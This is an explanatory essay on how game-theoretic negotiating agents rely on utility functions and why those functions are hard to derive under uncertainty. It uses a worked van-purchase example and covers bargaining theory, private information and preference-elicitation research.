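# Why game-theoretic negotiating agents depend on utility functions that are hard to derive under uncertainty

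## How a negotiating agent uses a utility function

Automated negotiation is the study and construction of computer programs that bargain. Such a program, called a negotiating agent, acts for a person or organisation, its principal. It negotiates with another party who wants something different and tries to reach terms that suit the principal. The field draws on artificial intelligence, social psychology and game theory, which studies how self-interested parties choose when each one's result depends on what the others do. An agent built on game theory uses a utility function, a rule that gives every possible deal a number, with higher numbers for deals the principal prefers. The agent bases nearly everything it does on these numbers, and researchers disagree about whether anyone can supply them reliably.

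*Automated Negotiation* (Jennings, Faratin and colleagues, 2001) describes negotiation as a search through a space of potential agreements. Each issue the parties have to settle adds a dimension to the space. Some negotiations have one issue, usually price, and others have hundreds. Each agent starts with a region of the space it would accept and, typically, a way of rating the points in it. The search ends when the parties find a point they all accept, or when the rules require them to stop.

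In a simple example of bilateral (two-party) bargaining, a firm wants to buy a used delivery van from a dealer, and each side sends an agent. The agents negotiate two issues: the price, which can be $10,000 to $14,000 in steps of $1,000, and the warranty, which can be none, 12 months or 24 months. A deal sets one value for each issue, so there are fifteen possible deals.

Neither side has to agree. A second dealer has quoted the firm $14,000 for an identical van with a 24-month warranty, and a wholesaler will pay the first dealer $10,500 for the van with no warranty. These fallbacks determine each side's reservation value, the utility below which a deal is worse for that side than no deal.

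Suppose a 24-month warranty would cost the dealer about $1,000 in repairs. With that warranty in the deal, the dealer gains at any price above $11,500 and the firm gains at any price below $14,000. The $2,500 difference is the surplus, the value that the two create by trading and must divide. If the firm values the warranty at about $2,670, it would pay at most about $11,330 without it. The dealer would still want $10,500, so the surplus would shrink to about $830. The parties are therefore opposed over the price but share an interest in including the warranty, and an agent can only find this out by comparing whole deals.

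### Where the numbers come from

For a long time many economists held that a person can rank deals but that it means nothing to ask how much better one is than another. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a text on decision theory, explains that this view, called ordinalism, threatened the idea of maximising expected utility because without quantities of utility there is nothing to average. In 1926 Frank Ramsey pointed to a solution based on the fact that choices made under uncertainty carry more information than a ranking does. John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944.

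Their method uses lotteries, which are gambles over outcomes with known probabilities. It assigns a utility of 0 to the firm's worst deal ($14,000, no warranty) and 1 to its best ($10,000, 24 months). To find the utility of a third deal, $13,000 with 24 months, the firm compares having that deal for certain with a gamble that yields the best deal with probability *p* and the worst deal otherwise. The firm will presumably gamble if *p* is 0.95 but not if it is 0.05. At some value in between, it has no preference. If that value is 0.55, the third deal has a utility of 0.55.

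Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that numbers obtained in this way represent all of a person's preferences among lotteries, provided that those preferences satisfy four axioms. The person will then always prefer the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the utility of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. In words, the axioms are:

- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
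- **Transitivity.** Someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- **Continuity.** If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. This excludes a firm that would not run the tiniest risk of going without a warranty for any saving in price.
- **Independence.** Someone who prefers A to B also prefers a gamble containing A to the same gamble with B put in A's place.

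Economists have criticized independence the most, since Maurice Allais devised pairs of gambles on which many people violate it. For a negotiating agent, though, completeness may be the more demanding assumption, because it doesn't allow the answer "I can't say". That answer is different from indifference. If the firm's manager is indifferent between $12,000 with 12 months and $13,000 with 24 months, taking $50 off the second deal should settle the choice. A manager who still has no view after the discount can't compare the two deals. No single utility function can represent this manager's preferences, because it assigns each deal a number, and any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. The fifteen van deals make 105 pairs, and completeness requires an answer for each pair and for every pair of lotteries over the deals.

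The resulting numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit, much as Celsius and Fahrenheit measure the same temperatures. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying them all by the same positive number, does not change the person's choices. These changes also preserve the relative size of differences between utilities, and utility with this property is called cardinal. Because each party's scale is arbitrary, the firm's 0.55 and the dealer's 0.60 are not comparable, and the theorem does not imply that the dealer is doing better.

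### Adding up the issues

Asking about lotteries for every deal becomes hopeless quickly. Ten issues with five possible values each make 9,765,625 deals, and large domains are enough of a problem in their own right that de Jonge (2025), in *Introduction to Automated Negotiation*, gives them a separate chapter. The usual shortcut is to score each issue separately and add the scores:

*u*(deal) = *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*v*ₙ

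Here *v*ᵢ is a score between 0 and 1 for the value that the deal gives to issue *i*, and *w*ᵢ is that issue's weight, its share of total utility. The weights sum to 1. With ten issues that each have five possible values, the designer now needs 39 numbers. Thirty are intermediate scores, three for each issue, and nine are weights, since the tenth weight follows from the others.

Say the firm puts a weight of 0.6 on price and 0.4 on warranty. Its score for price falls in a straight line from 1 at $10,000 to 0 at $14,000, and its scores for the warranty are 0 for none, 0.7 for 12 months and 1 for 24 months. Then $13,000 with 24 months comes to

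0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.15 + 0.40 = 0.55.

The dealer has weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Its price score rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the same range, and its warranty scores are 1 for none, 0.5 for 12 months and 0 for 24 months. The whole negotiation then fits in a small table, with the firm's utility first in each cell and the dealer's second.

| Warranty | $10,000 | $11,000 | $12,000 | $13,000 | $14,000 |
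|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.40 | 0.30 / 0.60 | 0.15 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| 12 months | 0.88 / 0.10 | 0.73 / 0.30 | 0.58 / 0.50 | 0.43 / 0.70 | 0.28 / 0.90 |
| 24 months | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.20 | 0.70 / 0.40 | 0.55 / 0.60 | 0.40 / 0.80 |

The same functions also give each side's reservation value, which is the utility of its fallback. The firm's fallback, a rival quote of $14,000 with a 24-month warranty, has a utility of 0.40. The dealer's, selling to a wholesaler for $10,500 with no warranty, has a utility of 0.30. Five of the fifteen deals leave both sides strictly better off than their fallbacks.

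The weights set an exchange rate between issues. For the firm, $1,000 off the price is worth 0.15 and a 24-month warranty is worth 0.40, so whoever chose the weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has in effect valued the warranty at about $2,670.

Adding scores is valid only if the issues don't interact. Suppose a firm buying a van faces one of two coin tosses. In the first, it pays $10,000 with a 24-month warranty on heads and $14,000 with no warranty on tails. In the second, it pays $10,000 with no warranty on heads and $14,000 with a 24-month warranty on tails. An additive function gives both tosses an expected utility of 0.5, implying that the firm is indifferent between them. But a firm that especially wants to avoid paying $14,000 without a warranty will prefer the second toss, and no choice of weights can represent that preference.

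### Accepting, offering and conceding

According to Jennings and colleagues, any negotiating agent must be able to make proposals and respond to them. Responding is simpler. When time has nearly run out, the firm's agent should accept any deal worth more than 0.40 and refuse anything worth less. Earlier, it can hold out for more, and one common rule is to accept an offer at least as good as the deal the agent was about to propose. Both rules only require comparing one deal with another, so the agent can apply them using just a ranking of the deals and the fallback.

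Making an offer is harder, because a deal that is splendid for the firm is worth little if the dealer refuses it. Suppose that one round remains. The firm's agent estimates a 30% chance that the dealer would accept $12,000 with 24 months and an 80% chance for $13,000 with 24 months. If the dealer refuses, the firm falls back on 0.40. The expected utilities are

0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.40 = 0.49 for the cheaper offer, and

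0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.52 for the dearer one,

so the agent should offer $13,000. This calculation does need cardinal numbers. Knowing that the firm would rather pay $12,000 says nothing about whether the saving justifies the extra risk of refusal.

The agent also uses the function to decide how fast to concede. A typical agent sets a target utility and lowers it as the deadline approaches. If the firm's target falls in a straight line from 1.00 to 0.40 over ten rounds, it drops by 0.06 a round, equivalent to $400. After five rounds the target is 0.70, and $12,000 with 24 months meets it. The agent won't consider $13,000 with 24 months until after eight rounds, when the target is 0.52. An agent with only a ranking could move one place down its list each round instead, but it wouldn't know how much value it was giving up with each step. In the van case, some steps down the firm's list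 are worth $800 and others about $130.

Some protocols (the rules for who may propose what and when) leave little room for this kind of strategy. Jennings and colleagues note that in certain auctions an agent can do no better than bid up to its true reservation value, but the agent still has to know that value.

### The Nash solution and alternating offers

Game theory has two standard accounts of where a bargain should end up. The older one is John Nash's, from 1950. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over disagreement:

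(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the utilities the parties get if they fail to agree. Nash showed that this is the only rule that meets four conditions. It never picks a deal when another would make one side better off at no cost to the other. It treats the parties alike when their positions are alike. It gives the same answer whatever zero and unit each side uses. And striking out deals that the rule would not have picked anyway leaves its choice as it was.

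In the van case, the solution is $13,000 with 24 months, whose gains of 0.15 and 0.30 have the largest product, 0.045. The next largest is 0.18 × 0.20 = 0.036, for $12,000 with 12 months. If the parties could name any price, the solution would be $12,750 with 24 months, which splits the $2,500 surplus evenly.

The Nash solution requires cardinal utilities. Doubling all of the firm's utilities doubles every product, so the same deal still wins. But lowering the firm's utility for $13,000 with 24 months from 0.55 to 0.50 moves the solution to $12,000 with 12 months, even though the firm still ranks the fifteen deals in the same order. The formula also requires both parties' utilities and fallbacks, which each side normally keeps private.

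The other account models the haggling step by step. Under the alternating-offers protocol, the parties take turns proposing deals until one accepts the other's proposal. The protocol itself requires no numbers, which is partly why designers of agents find it convenient. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein worked out what rational players would do under it if delay reduces the value of a deal. If both sides know everything about each other, and the surplus shrinks to a fraction *d* of its size with every round, the first proposer immediately offers a split that keeps 1/(1 + *d*) of the surplus for itself and leaves *d*/(1 + *d*) for the other party, who accepts. With *d* at 0.9 and the warranty settled at 24 months, a firm that moves first would get about $1,316 of the $2,500 and the dealer about $1,184. As the players become more patient, the split approaches the Nash solution.

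Rubinstein's players face no gambles, so they only need to rank the possible deals. The ranking must take account of dates as well as prices, so that a player can tell whether $12,800 today is better than $12,700 next week. If the players are unsure of each other's limits or patience, they again have to weigh probabilities, and for that they need cardinal utility.

### A function written before any choice

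Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that a person already has preferences over lotteries, and show that a utility function can summarise them. They don't claim that the person consults this function or knows about it. If an economist attributes the wrong utilities to the firm's manager, the manager's next decision may well reveal the error, and the economist can correct the figures.

The designer of a negotiating agent works in the opposite direction. The agent has no preferences until someone enters the weights and scores. It then derives its choices from them, so its behaviour will agree with the function even if the function is wrong. If the manager would pay only $1,500 for the warranty but the function values it at $2,670, the agent will keep trading at $2,670 and will look rational. No one will notice the mistake unless the manager looks at a deal and objects.

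## The argument against relying on a utility function, and game theory's reply

Debenham and Simoff (2006), in *A Foundation for Informed Negotiation*, argue that designers usually don't know enough to get the utility function right, because they face "massive uncertainties" about both the agent's priorities and the raw data. They propose an agent that may have no utility function and works instead from the information it receives, such as offers, refusals and market prices.

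Two years earlier, Debenham's *Bargaining with Information* started instead from the observation that agents do not always maximise utility. He wrote that someone buys a hat, a car or a house because she feels comfortable with the terms, and that she becomes comfortable by gathering and checking information. Both papers say that an agent may be unable to specify its utility function precisely or with certainty, but only the later one attributes this to the inputs. The difference matters because a principal might have definite preferences that nobody can find out, or no definite preferences at all.

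### The premises

Debenham and Simoff make their case in a few sentences. Written out in full, it has six premises and a conclusion.

1. A game-theoretic agent acts by maximising a utility function that someone supplies. (Stated.)
2. In practice, someone must derive that function from the principal's priorities and from data about the deal. (Stated.)
3. The priorities and the data are both very uncertain. (Stated.)
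4. Errors in them pass into the function and then into the agent's decisions, where they are large enough to matter. (Unstated.)
5. Game theory can't solve the problem by including the uncertainty in its calculations. (Unstated.)
6. An agent that works from what it observes avoids these errors, or at least makes smaller ones. (Unstated.)

Therefore, designers should build the agent on what it observes. (Stated, as a proposal.)

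The argument relies heavily on the third premise, which gets little support. Debenham and Simoff cite one case study on acquiring knowledge from users, and quote a quip attributed to the film producer Samuel Goldwyn: "I paid too much for it, but its worth it." They don't measure how uncertain the inputs are. The fourth premise doesn't always hold, since an agent that misjudges a warranty by $50 will often strike the same bargain.

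A game theorist would object most to the fifth premise, because game theorists have spent decades putting uncertainty into their models. How well that works depends on what the agent is uncertain about. Debenham and Simoff name priorities and data, and elsewhere in the paper they also deal with the opponent's preferences and its reliability. For the firm buying a van, the four uncertainties are:

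- its own priorities, such as how much more it would pay to avoid the risk of a large repair bill;
- the facts that determine what the terms are worth, such as how likely the van is to break down;
- the opponent's preferences, including the lowest price the dealer would take;
- whether the other side will keep the deal, for instance by honouring the warranty in its twentieth month.

### Uncertain facts

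Expected utility deals with uncertain facts directly. Suppose a breakdown during the 24-month warranty would cost the firm $6,000 in repairs and lost deliveries. If the chance of a breakdown is 25%, the warranty saves the firm $1,500 on average. If the chance is 40%, it saves $2,400. A firm that finds the two probabilities equally plausible and cares only about average cost should value the warranty at $1,950, and it can negotiate without first deciding which probability is right.

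The firm can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to pay for more information. If the dealer asks $2,000 for the warranty, the firm should decline, because the warranty's expected value is only $1,950. But suppose a mechanic could tell the firm which figure is right. Half the time, the firm would learn that the warranty is worth $2,400, buy it and gain $400. The mechanic's report is therefore worth up to $200. Debenham and Simoff say their agent actively looks for missing information, but an agent that maximises expected utility also has a reason to look, and it can calculate how much to pay.

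### Facts that only the seller knows

A simple average is misleading if the other side knows the facts and acts on them. Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The Winner's Curse in Bilateral Negotiations*, illustrated this with a buyer who can make one final offer for a company. Under its present managers, the company is worth *v* dollars a share, and every value from 0 to 100 is equally likely. The managers know *v* and the buyer does not. The company would be worth 1.5*v* to the buyer, so unless *v* is 0, some price would benefit both sides.

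The tempting calculation is that the company is worth $50 on average to its managers and $75 to the buyer, so an offer of $60 should earn $15. But the managers accept $60 only if *v* is at most 60. The companies that the buyer can get for $60 are worth $30 on average to their managers and $45 to the buyer, who loses $15. For any offer *x* up to $100:

- the chance that the managers accept is *x*/100;
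- if they accept, *v* averages *x*/2;
- the company is then worth 1.5 × *x*/2 = 0.75*x* to the buyer;
- the buyer's expected profit is (*x*/100) × (0.75*x* − *x*) = −0.0025*x*².

The buyer's expected profit is negative for every positive offer. Offers above $100 lose even more, because the managers accept them all and the company is still worth only $75 on average. The buyer should therefore offer nothing, even though a sale would almost always create value.

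The conclusion depends on how the buyer adds value. If the company is instead worth *v* + 30 to the buyer, the expected profit is (*x*/100) × (30 − *x*/2), which reaches its maximum of $4.50 at an offer of $30. The same method therefore shows that the buyer should make an offer in this version but not in the other.

People tend to overbid in this problem. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports that 123 people tried the 1.5*v* version without financial incentives and 66 tried it with them. In both groups, more than 90% made a positive offer, and a majority offered between $50 and $75. In a later experiment, 69 MBA students played it 20 times for money and were told the result after each round. Only five learned to bid a dollar or less. *The Origin of the Winner's Curse* (2009) describes this tendency as robust and persistent.

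These results count against building an agent around a buyer's sense of comfort, since most of these buyers were evidently comfortable with offers that lose money on average. Although Debenham's buyer would first try to learn more about the company, it would still need the kind of calculation that game theory provides to know what an acceptance would reveal.

### What the opponent wants

Debenham and Simoff complain that game theory's advice depends on assumptions about the opponent's "internals". They give the example of a seller who must guess the range in which the buyer's valuation lies. If every value in the range is equally likely, the seller's best offer is halfway between its own valuation and the top of the range. A seller who values an item at $10 and puts the top at $24 should ask for $17. If the top is really $20, it should have asked for $15. (Their own agent replaces the guessed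 top with a price that the buyer has refused.)

In 1967 and 1968, John Harsanyi developed what became the standard treatment of this problem. He gave each player a type, which represents all the relevant information that only that player has, such as its valuation or deadline. *An agenda-based framework for multi-issue negotiation* (Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings, 2004) explains that the players start with the same probability distribution over this private information, and everyone knows that they do. Each player then learns only its own type. A strategy specifies what a player would do for each type it could have, and the strategies are in equilibrium when no type of any player could do better by changing its plan while the other players keep to theirs.

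Suppose the firm and the dealer have agreed on a 24-month warranty, and the firm can make one final offer on price. The dealer will accept $11,500 or more if the wholesaler has offered $10,500 for the van, and $13,000 or more if the wholesaler has offered $12,000. The firm will pay up to $14,000. A price of $11,500 would leave the firm $2,500 better off, but only a dealer with the worse fallback would accept it. Either type of dealer would accept $13,000, which would leave the firm $1,000 better off. If *p* is the probability of the worse fallback, the low offer is better when 2,500*p* is more than 1,000, so the firm only needs to judge whether *p* is above 0.4, not which type of dealer it faces.

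Fatima, Wooldridge and Jennings apply this reasoning to software agents in *Optimal Negotiation Strategies for Agents with Incomplete Information*. They consider a buyer who gains by settling late but does not know which of two deadlines the seller has. The buyer can safely reach the seller's price by the earlier deadline, or wait for the later one and risk having no deal. In one of their calculations, waiting was better when the probability of the earlier deadline was below about 0.3. A longer gap between the deadlines raised that threshold.

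### What private information costs

Even agents that handle such probabilities perfectly will miss some good deals. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) studies a seller and a buyer bargaining over one object. Each knows its own valuation but has only a probability distribution for the other's. The valuations are independent, their ranges overlap, and every value within each range is possible. The paper proves that, if either party can walk away and no outsider provides a subsidy, no bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

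The obstacle is that both sides can gain by misstating their valuations. A seller who claims to need more may get a better price, and a buyer who claims to value the object less may pay a lower one. Myerson and Satterthwaite used the revelation principle to show that no set of rules could avoid this. For any equilibrium of any procedure, one can construct another procedure with the same results in which both parties do best by reporting their valuations honestly to a coordinator. Myerson and Satterthwaite therefore only had to prove that no honest procedure works.

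They also calculated the loss for a simple case. If both valuations are equally likely to lie anywhere from $0 to $100, the best possible procedure produces a trade only when the buyer's valuation is at least $25 above the seller's. In one game that achieves this, both sides name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, the seller names two-thirds of its valuation plus $25, and the buyer names two-thirds of its valuation plus $8.33. A seller who values the object at $40 will name $51.67, and a buyer who values it at $60 will name $48.33. They fail to trade, although a sale would have created $20 of value.

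About 44% of the worthwhile trades fail in this way, but they are the least valuable ones, so the parties lose only about 16% of the total gains. To make every worthwhile trade go through, an outsider would have to contribute an average of $16.67 to each negotiation, as much as the parties could expect to gain from trading.

Later work has qualified the theorem. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that the parties lose at most half of the possible gains to private information if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia) showed that the impossibility depends on utility functions in which each extra dollar is worth the same however many the party already has. If the parties are sufficiently averse to risk, efficient trade becomes possible. How much the parties lose to private information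 therefore depends on the shape of their utility functions, which a designer may not know.

Most of this theory also concerns a single object and its price. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, describe two assets as a minimal step beyond the classical setting, yet each party's type in their model already has three dimensions. Commercial negotiations over price, delivery, quality and payment would require many more.

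Debenham and Simoff cite Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem as evidence that two-party bargaining is inherently inefficient, and accept that it limits their own work. They are right, because the inefficiency comes from private information and self-interest. A principal who wants the best price has a reason to hide its limit, whatever kind of agent it uses.

### Whether the other side will keep the deal

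Debenham and Simoff would judge an opponent's reliability from sites that rate retailers, from its reputation in past trades, or by using an escrow service, a third party that holds the payment until both sides have performed. A game-theoretic agent can use the same evidence to estimate a probability. For the firm, $13,000 with a 24-month warranty has a utility of 0.55. If the dealer won't honour the warranty, the firm has in effect paid $13,000 for a van without one, which has a utility of 0.15. With a 10% chance of that, the deal's expected utility is

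0.9 × 0.55 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.51.

This is still better than the firm's fallback of 0.40. The firm should refuse only if the chance exceeds 37.5%.

As in the company purchase, the firm should also consider what the offer implies about the dealer. A warranty costs little to a dealer who doesn't intend to honour it. Suppose 10% of dealers are unreliable and always offer these terms, while reliable dealers offer them one time in five. Of every 100 dealers, 10 unreliable and 18 reliable ones will make the offer, so the chance that this dealer is unreliable is 10/28, or about 36%. The expected utility falls to about 0.41, barely above the fallback. Reliability poses no special difficulty for game theory, but the agent needs good estimates of how both kinds of dealer behave.

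### Where the probabilities come from

All of these replies require probabilities, and Harsanyi's model also requires both sides to start with the same probabilities and know that they do. The economist Robert Wilson made the best-known objection to this in 1987. He accepted that players may all know the rules of trading, but thought game theorists were wrong to also treat one player's beliefs about another's preferences as common knowledge. He wanted theorists to keep weakening such assumptions until their models applied to practical problems.

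Fatima and colleagues raise a similar objection about negotiating agents. They point out that an agent learns about opponents mostly from earlier encounters, so its opponent won't know what it believes. They therefore treat each agent's information as private and show that the agents' strategies can still form an equilibrium. This removes the assumption that Wilson criticized most, at least in their model, but each agent still needs its own probabilities.

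Wilson's objection applies more to some cases than to others. In the company purchase, the managers only have to compare the offer with *v*, so it doesn't matter what they think the buyer believes. The same is true of a final offer on the van. In a longer negotiation, the dealer might refuse a good price to appear to have a better fallback. Whether this works depends on how the firm interprets the refusal, which depends on what the firm thinks the dealer believes. Without shared probabilities, this reasoning has no obvious stopping point.

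A procedure that doesn't need shared probabilities won't remove the inefficiency. As Myerson and Satterthwaite note, William Vickrey had already considered procedures in which honesty is the best policy whatever the other side does. He showed that these can't always produce efficient trade without a subsidy.

Even an agent that needs only its own probabilities can do badly if they are wrong. Suppose the buyer of the company believes that *v* lies between 50 and 100. Its best offer is now $100, which the managers will always accept, and it expects the company to be worth $112.50 on average. If *v* can really be anything from 0 to 100, the company is worth only $75 on average and the buyer loses an average of $25. With the correct range, its best offer would have been nothing. Debenham and Simoff's fourth premise is correct in this case, because the buyer cannot tell from the calculation that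 its belief is wrong.

### The principal's own priorities

Game theory's reply therefore works well for uncertain facts. It also works for the opponent's preferences and reliability, as long as the agent can find reasonable probabilities for them. But in each case the agent already knows what its principal wants. The buyer of the company knows that it wants to make money, even though it is unsure what the company is worth. Myerson and Satterthwaite state that each party knows its own valuation when bargaining begins. In Fatima and colleagues' model of uncertain deadlines, the buyer considers two possible deadlines and two possible price limits for the seller, but has a single deadline, price limit and utility function of its own.

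Some uncertainty about priorities is uncertainty about facts. A manager may be unsure what a warranty is worth because they don't know how often vans break down, and averaging over the possible breakdown rates deals with that. But a manager who knows the odds may still be unsure about things that facts about the vans can't settle, such as how much extra to pay for protection against a $6,000 bill, or whether this year's budget matters more than dependable deliveries.

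A game theorist might extend Harsanyi's method and treat the principal as another player of unknown type. The agent could suppose that the manager values the warranty at either $1,500 or $2,670, and give each figure a probability. This is reasonable, but harder to do for a principal than for an opponent. The firm's agent learns something about the dealer each time the dealer accepts or refuses an offer, but it can learn about its own manager only by asking questions that people often find difficult to answer.

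Uncertainty about the utility function also makes averaging difficult. Expected utility uses one function to average over many possible facts. If the function itself is uncertain, the agent has to combine several functions whose units are arbitrary, and doubling all the numbers in one of them doubles its influence on the average. The agent can measure everything in dollars if the functions agree on what a dollar is worth. Otherwise, someone has to choose a common scale, and the manager's choices among deals won't determine which scale is right.

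Finally, assigning a probability to each possible utility function assumes that one of them is correct, which may be false if a manager's preferences are incomplete. Debenham's 2004 claim that an agent may not have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is therefore more serious than the complaint about poor data, because better data would not help if there is no function to estimate.

Game theorists can fairly answer that every agent needs some account of what its principal wants. For Debenham and Simoff's agent, someone has to enter by hand the probability that each deal is acceptable on subjective grounds. Uncertain priorities are a reason to prefer their agent only if people can supply those probabilities more reliably than utilities, and Debenham and Simoff offer no evidence that people can.

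## Why people's priorities are hard to turn into numbers

Debenham and Simoff gave little evidence that a principal's priorities are uncertain, but psychologists and decision analysts have gathered a good deal. Decision analysts help people make difficult choices by working out their probabilities and utilities. They have standard methods for eliciting someone's preferences by asking questions or observing choices. If a person has a utility function and reports it correctly, every method should produce the same one, but in experiments different methods often produce different ones.

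### From an interview to a utility function

Suppose an analyst interviews the firm's manager about the van. The analyst starts with the price, assumes a 24-month warranty throughout, and gives $10,000 a score of 1 and $14,000 a score of 0. The manager has to supply the scores for the prices in between.

One way to get them is the standard gamble, which is von Neumann and Morgenstern's lottery method put as a question: "Would you rather pay $12,000 for certain, or take a gamble with a 90% chance of paying $10,000 and a 10% chance of paying $14,000?" The analyst varies the odds until the manager has no preference. If that happens when the chance of the low price is 60%, the score for $12,000 is

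0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6.

The analyst could instead fix the probability and let the manager name a price: "A coin toss will decide whether you pay $10,000 or $14,000. What certain price would be just as good?" Suppose the manager says $11,800. This is the certainty equivalent of the toss, and its score is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5.

A coin toss between $10,000 and $11,800 then gives the price that scores 0.75, and one between $11,800 and $14,000 gives the price that scores 0.25, so three answers are enough to sketch the curve.

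That leaves the weights. In swing weighting, the analyst asks the manager to imagine the worst possible deal, $14,000 with no warranty, and says: "You may move one issue from its worst value to its best. Which would you move?" The manager picks the price, and that swing gets 100 points. The analyst then asks how many points the other swing deserves, from no warranty to 24 months. If the manager says 67, the weights are

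100/167 = 0.60 for price and 67/167 = 0.40 for warranty.

The question is about swings because a weight is meaningful only for a particular range. A warranty may matter a lot to the firm in general, but it should get hardly any weight if the only choice is between 23 and 24 months.

Negotiation software often uses a quicker method called direct rating. Users of Inspire, a web-based system that researchers and teachers have used since the 1990s, divide 100 points among the issues. They then score the options on each issue, giving the best option all of the issue's points and the worst option zero. Users don't have to think about gambles, but the scores don't measure their attitudes toward risk.

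### Answers that depend on the question

The manager's two answers about price contradict each other. The standard gamble gave $12,000 a score of 0.6, but the coin toss gave $11,800, a better price, only 0.5. If the score fell in a straight line as the price rose, $12,000 would get 0.50 and $11,800 would get 0.55. The manager therefore looks risk-averse in the first answer and risk-seeking in the second. An agent built on the first answer would make safer offers than one built on the second.

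These answers are invented, but they differ in the direction that John Hershey, Howard Kunreuther and Paul Schoemaker reported in 1982. The three researchers compared ways of asking about gambles that should all yield the same utility function. People generally seemed more willing to take risks when they named a certainty equivalent than when they named a probability. Their answers also varied with the probabilities and sums of money in the gambles, whether a gamble mixed gains and losses, and whether they were taking on a risk or getting rid of one. An analyst has to choose all these details before asking anything, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one choice to another.

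Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had found a more striking inconsistency in 1971. In one of their experiments, 173 students chose between pairs of bets with almost the same expected value. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1 (an expected value of $3.95), and the riskier bet offered a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2 ($3.94). The students later stated the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Most of them (127, or 73%) put a higher price on the riskier bet in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. The opposite inconsistency was much rarer, so careless answers can't explain the result.

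Such a preference reversal can cost people money. Suppose someone prefers the safer bet but values it at $4 and the long shot at $6, and will trade at those values. A dealer can sell them the long shot for $6, swap it for the safer bet, which they prefer, and buy that back for $4. They end up with neither bet and $2 less than they started with.

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect came from poor experimental technique, such as weak incentives, but they tried to eliminate it in 1979 and failed. In 1990 Amos Tversky, Slovic and Daniel Kahneman traced about two-thirds of the reversals they observed to people overpricing the long shot, probably because a question about dollars draws attention to the dollar amounts and away from the odds. For a negotiating agent, this means that the same manager may supply one utility function when pricing deals and another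 when choosing between them, even on the same afternoon.

Weights have a problem of their own. Suppose the dealer rules out the extreme prices, leaving a range of $11,000 to $13,000. The swing in price is now worth half as much to the firm as before, while the swing in warranty is worth the same. The weights should therefore change from 0.60 and 0.40 to

0.30/0.70 = 0.43 for price and 0.40/0.70 = 0.57 for warranty.

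A manager who keeps the weights at 0.60 and 0.40 because price is still the more important issue unintentionally cuts the implied value of the warranty from about $2,670 to about $1,330. In 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber changed the range of possible outcomes and found that people didn't adjust their weights enough to match. Swing weighting should help because its question includes the range. Inspire's users divide 100 points among the issues before they score any options, so the question itself doesn't direct them to the range.

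The way a negotiation is presented can also change how people bargain. Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010), in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, gave people the same one-shot negotiation in two forms. In one, the players exchanged coloured chips that they needed to move across a board towards a goal. In the other, they saw a table listing both sides' payoffs for each possible exchange. The payoffs were identical in the two forms, and each player's score depended only on their own result, yet people were more helpful to each other on the board. A designer who learned a principal's preferences from payoff tables might therefore build an agent that bargains harder than the principal would.

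People don't judge a deal only by its terms, which makes their priorities harder to turn into numbers. *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf* (Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) points out that feelings about an agreement also depend on how the parties reached it, how it is described and what the other side seems to have gained. A manager may be happy with a price of $13,000 until learning that the dealer would have taken $11,500. A utility function that scores only price and warranty gives the deal the same value before and after the manager learns this.

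### Copying preferences that someone has already stated

All these experiments asked people about their own preferences, so the researchers had no correct answers to check the replies against. Inspire allows a cleaner test because its users can negotiate for an imaginary principal whose preferences the experimenters have written down. *The Accuracy of Symmetric Negotiation Support* cites Inspire experiments by Ewa Roszkowska and Tomasz Wachowicz in which negotiators sometimes misused direct rating, even though it is a simple method.

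The students in these experiments represented either a musician or a broadcasting company. They negotiated a contract with four issues: the number of concerts, the number of songs, royalties and a signing bonus. Each student read a description of the principal's preferences, with circles whose sizes showed how important each issue and option was. In a later round, bars replaced the circles. After reading the description, the students entered their scores, knowing that their preparation and results would count towards a course grade.

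The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. One was ordinal accuracy, meaning whether a student's scores put the issues, and the options on each issue, in the right order. Each student had five rankings to reproduce. Among students representing the musician, 38 of the 174 who saw circles and 36 of the 161 who saw bars got all five right, about 22% in both rounds. Students representing the broadcaster did better, with 69 of the 176 who saw circles (39%) getting all five right. About 7% of the musician's representatives got none right.

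Cardinal inaccuracy measures how far the agent's numbers are from the principal's. It adds the errors in the weights to the errors in the option scores, with each option error multiplied by the principal's weight for that issue. If the van buyer's true weights are 60 and 40 points and the agent enters 70 and 30, the weights contribute 20 points of error. If the agent also scores a 12-month warranty at 0.5 instead of 0.7, that adds 0.2 × 40 = 8 points, for a total of 28. Students who made ranking mistakes also tended to have larger errors on this measure.

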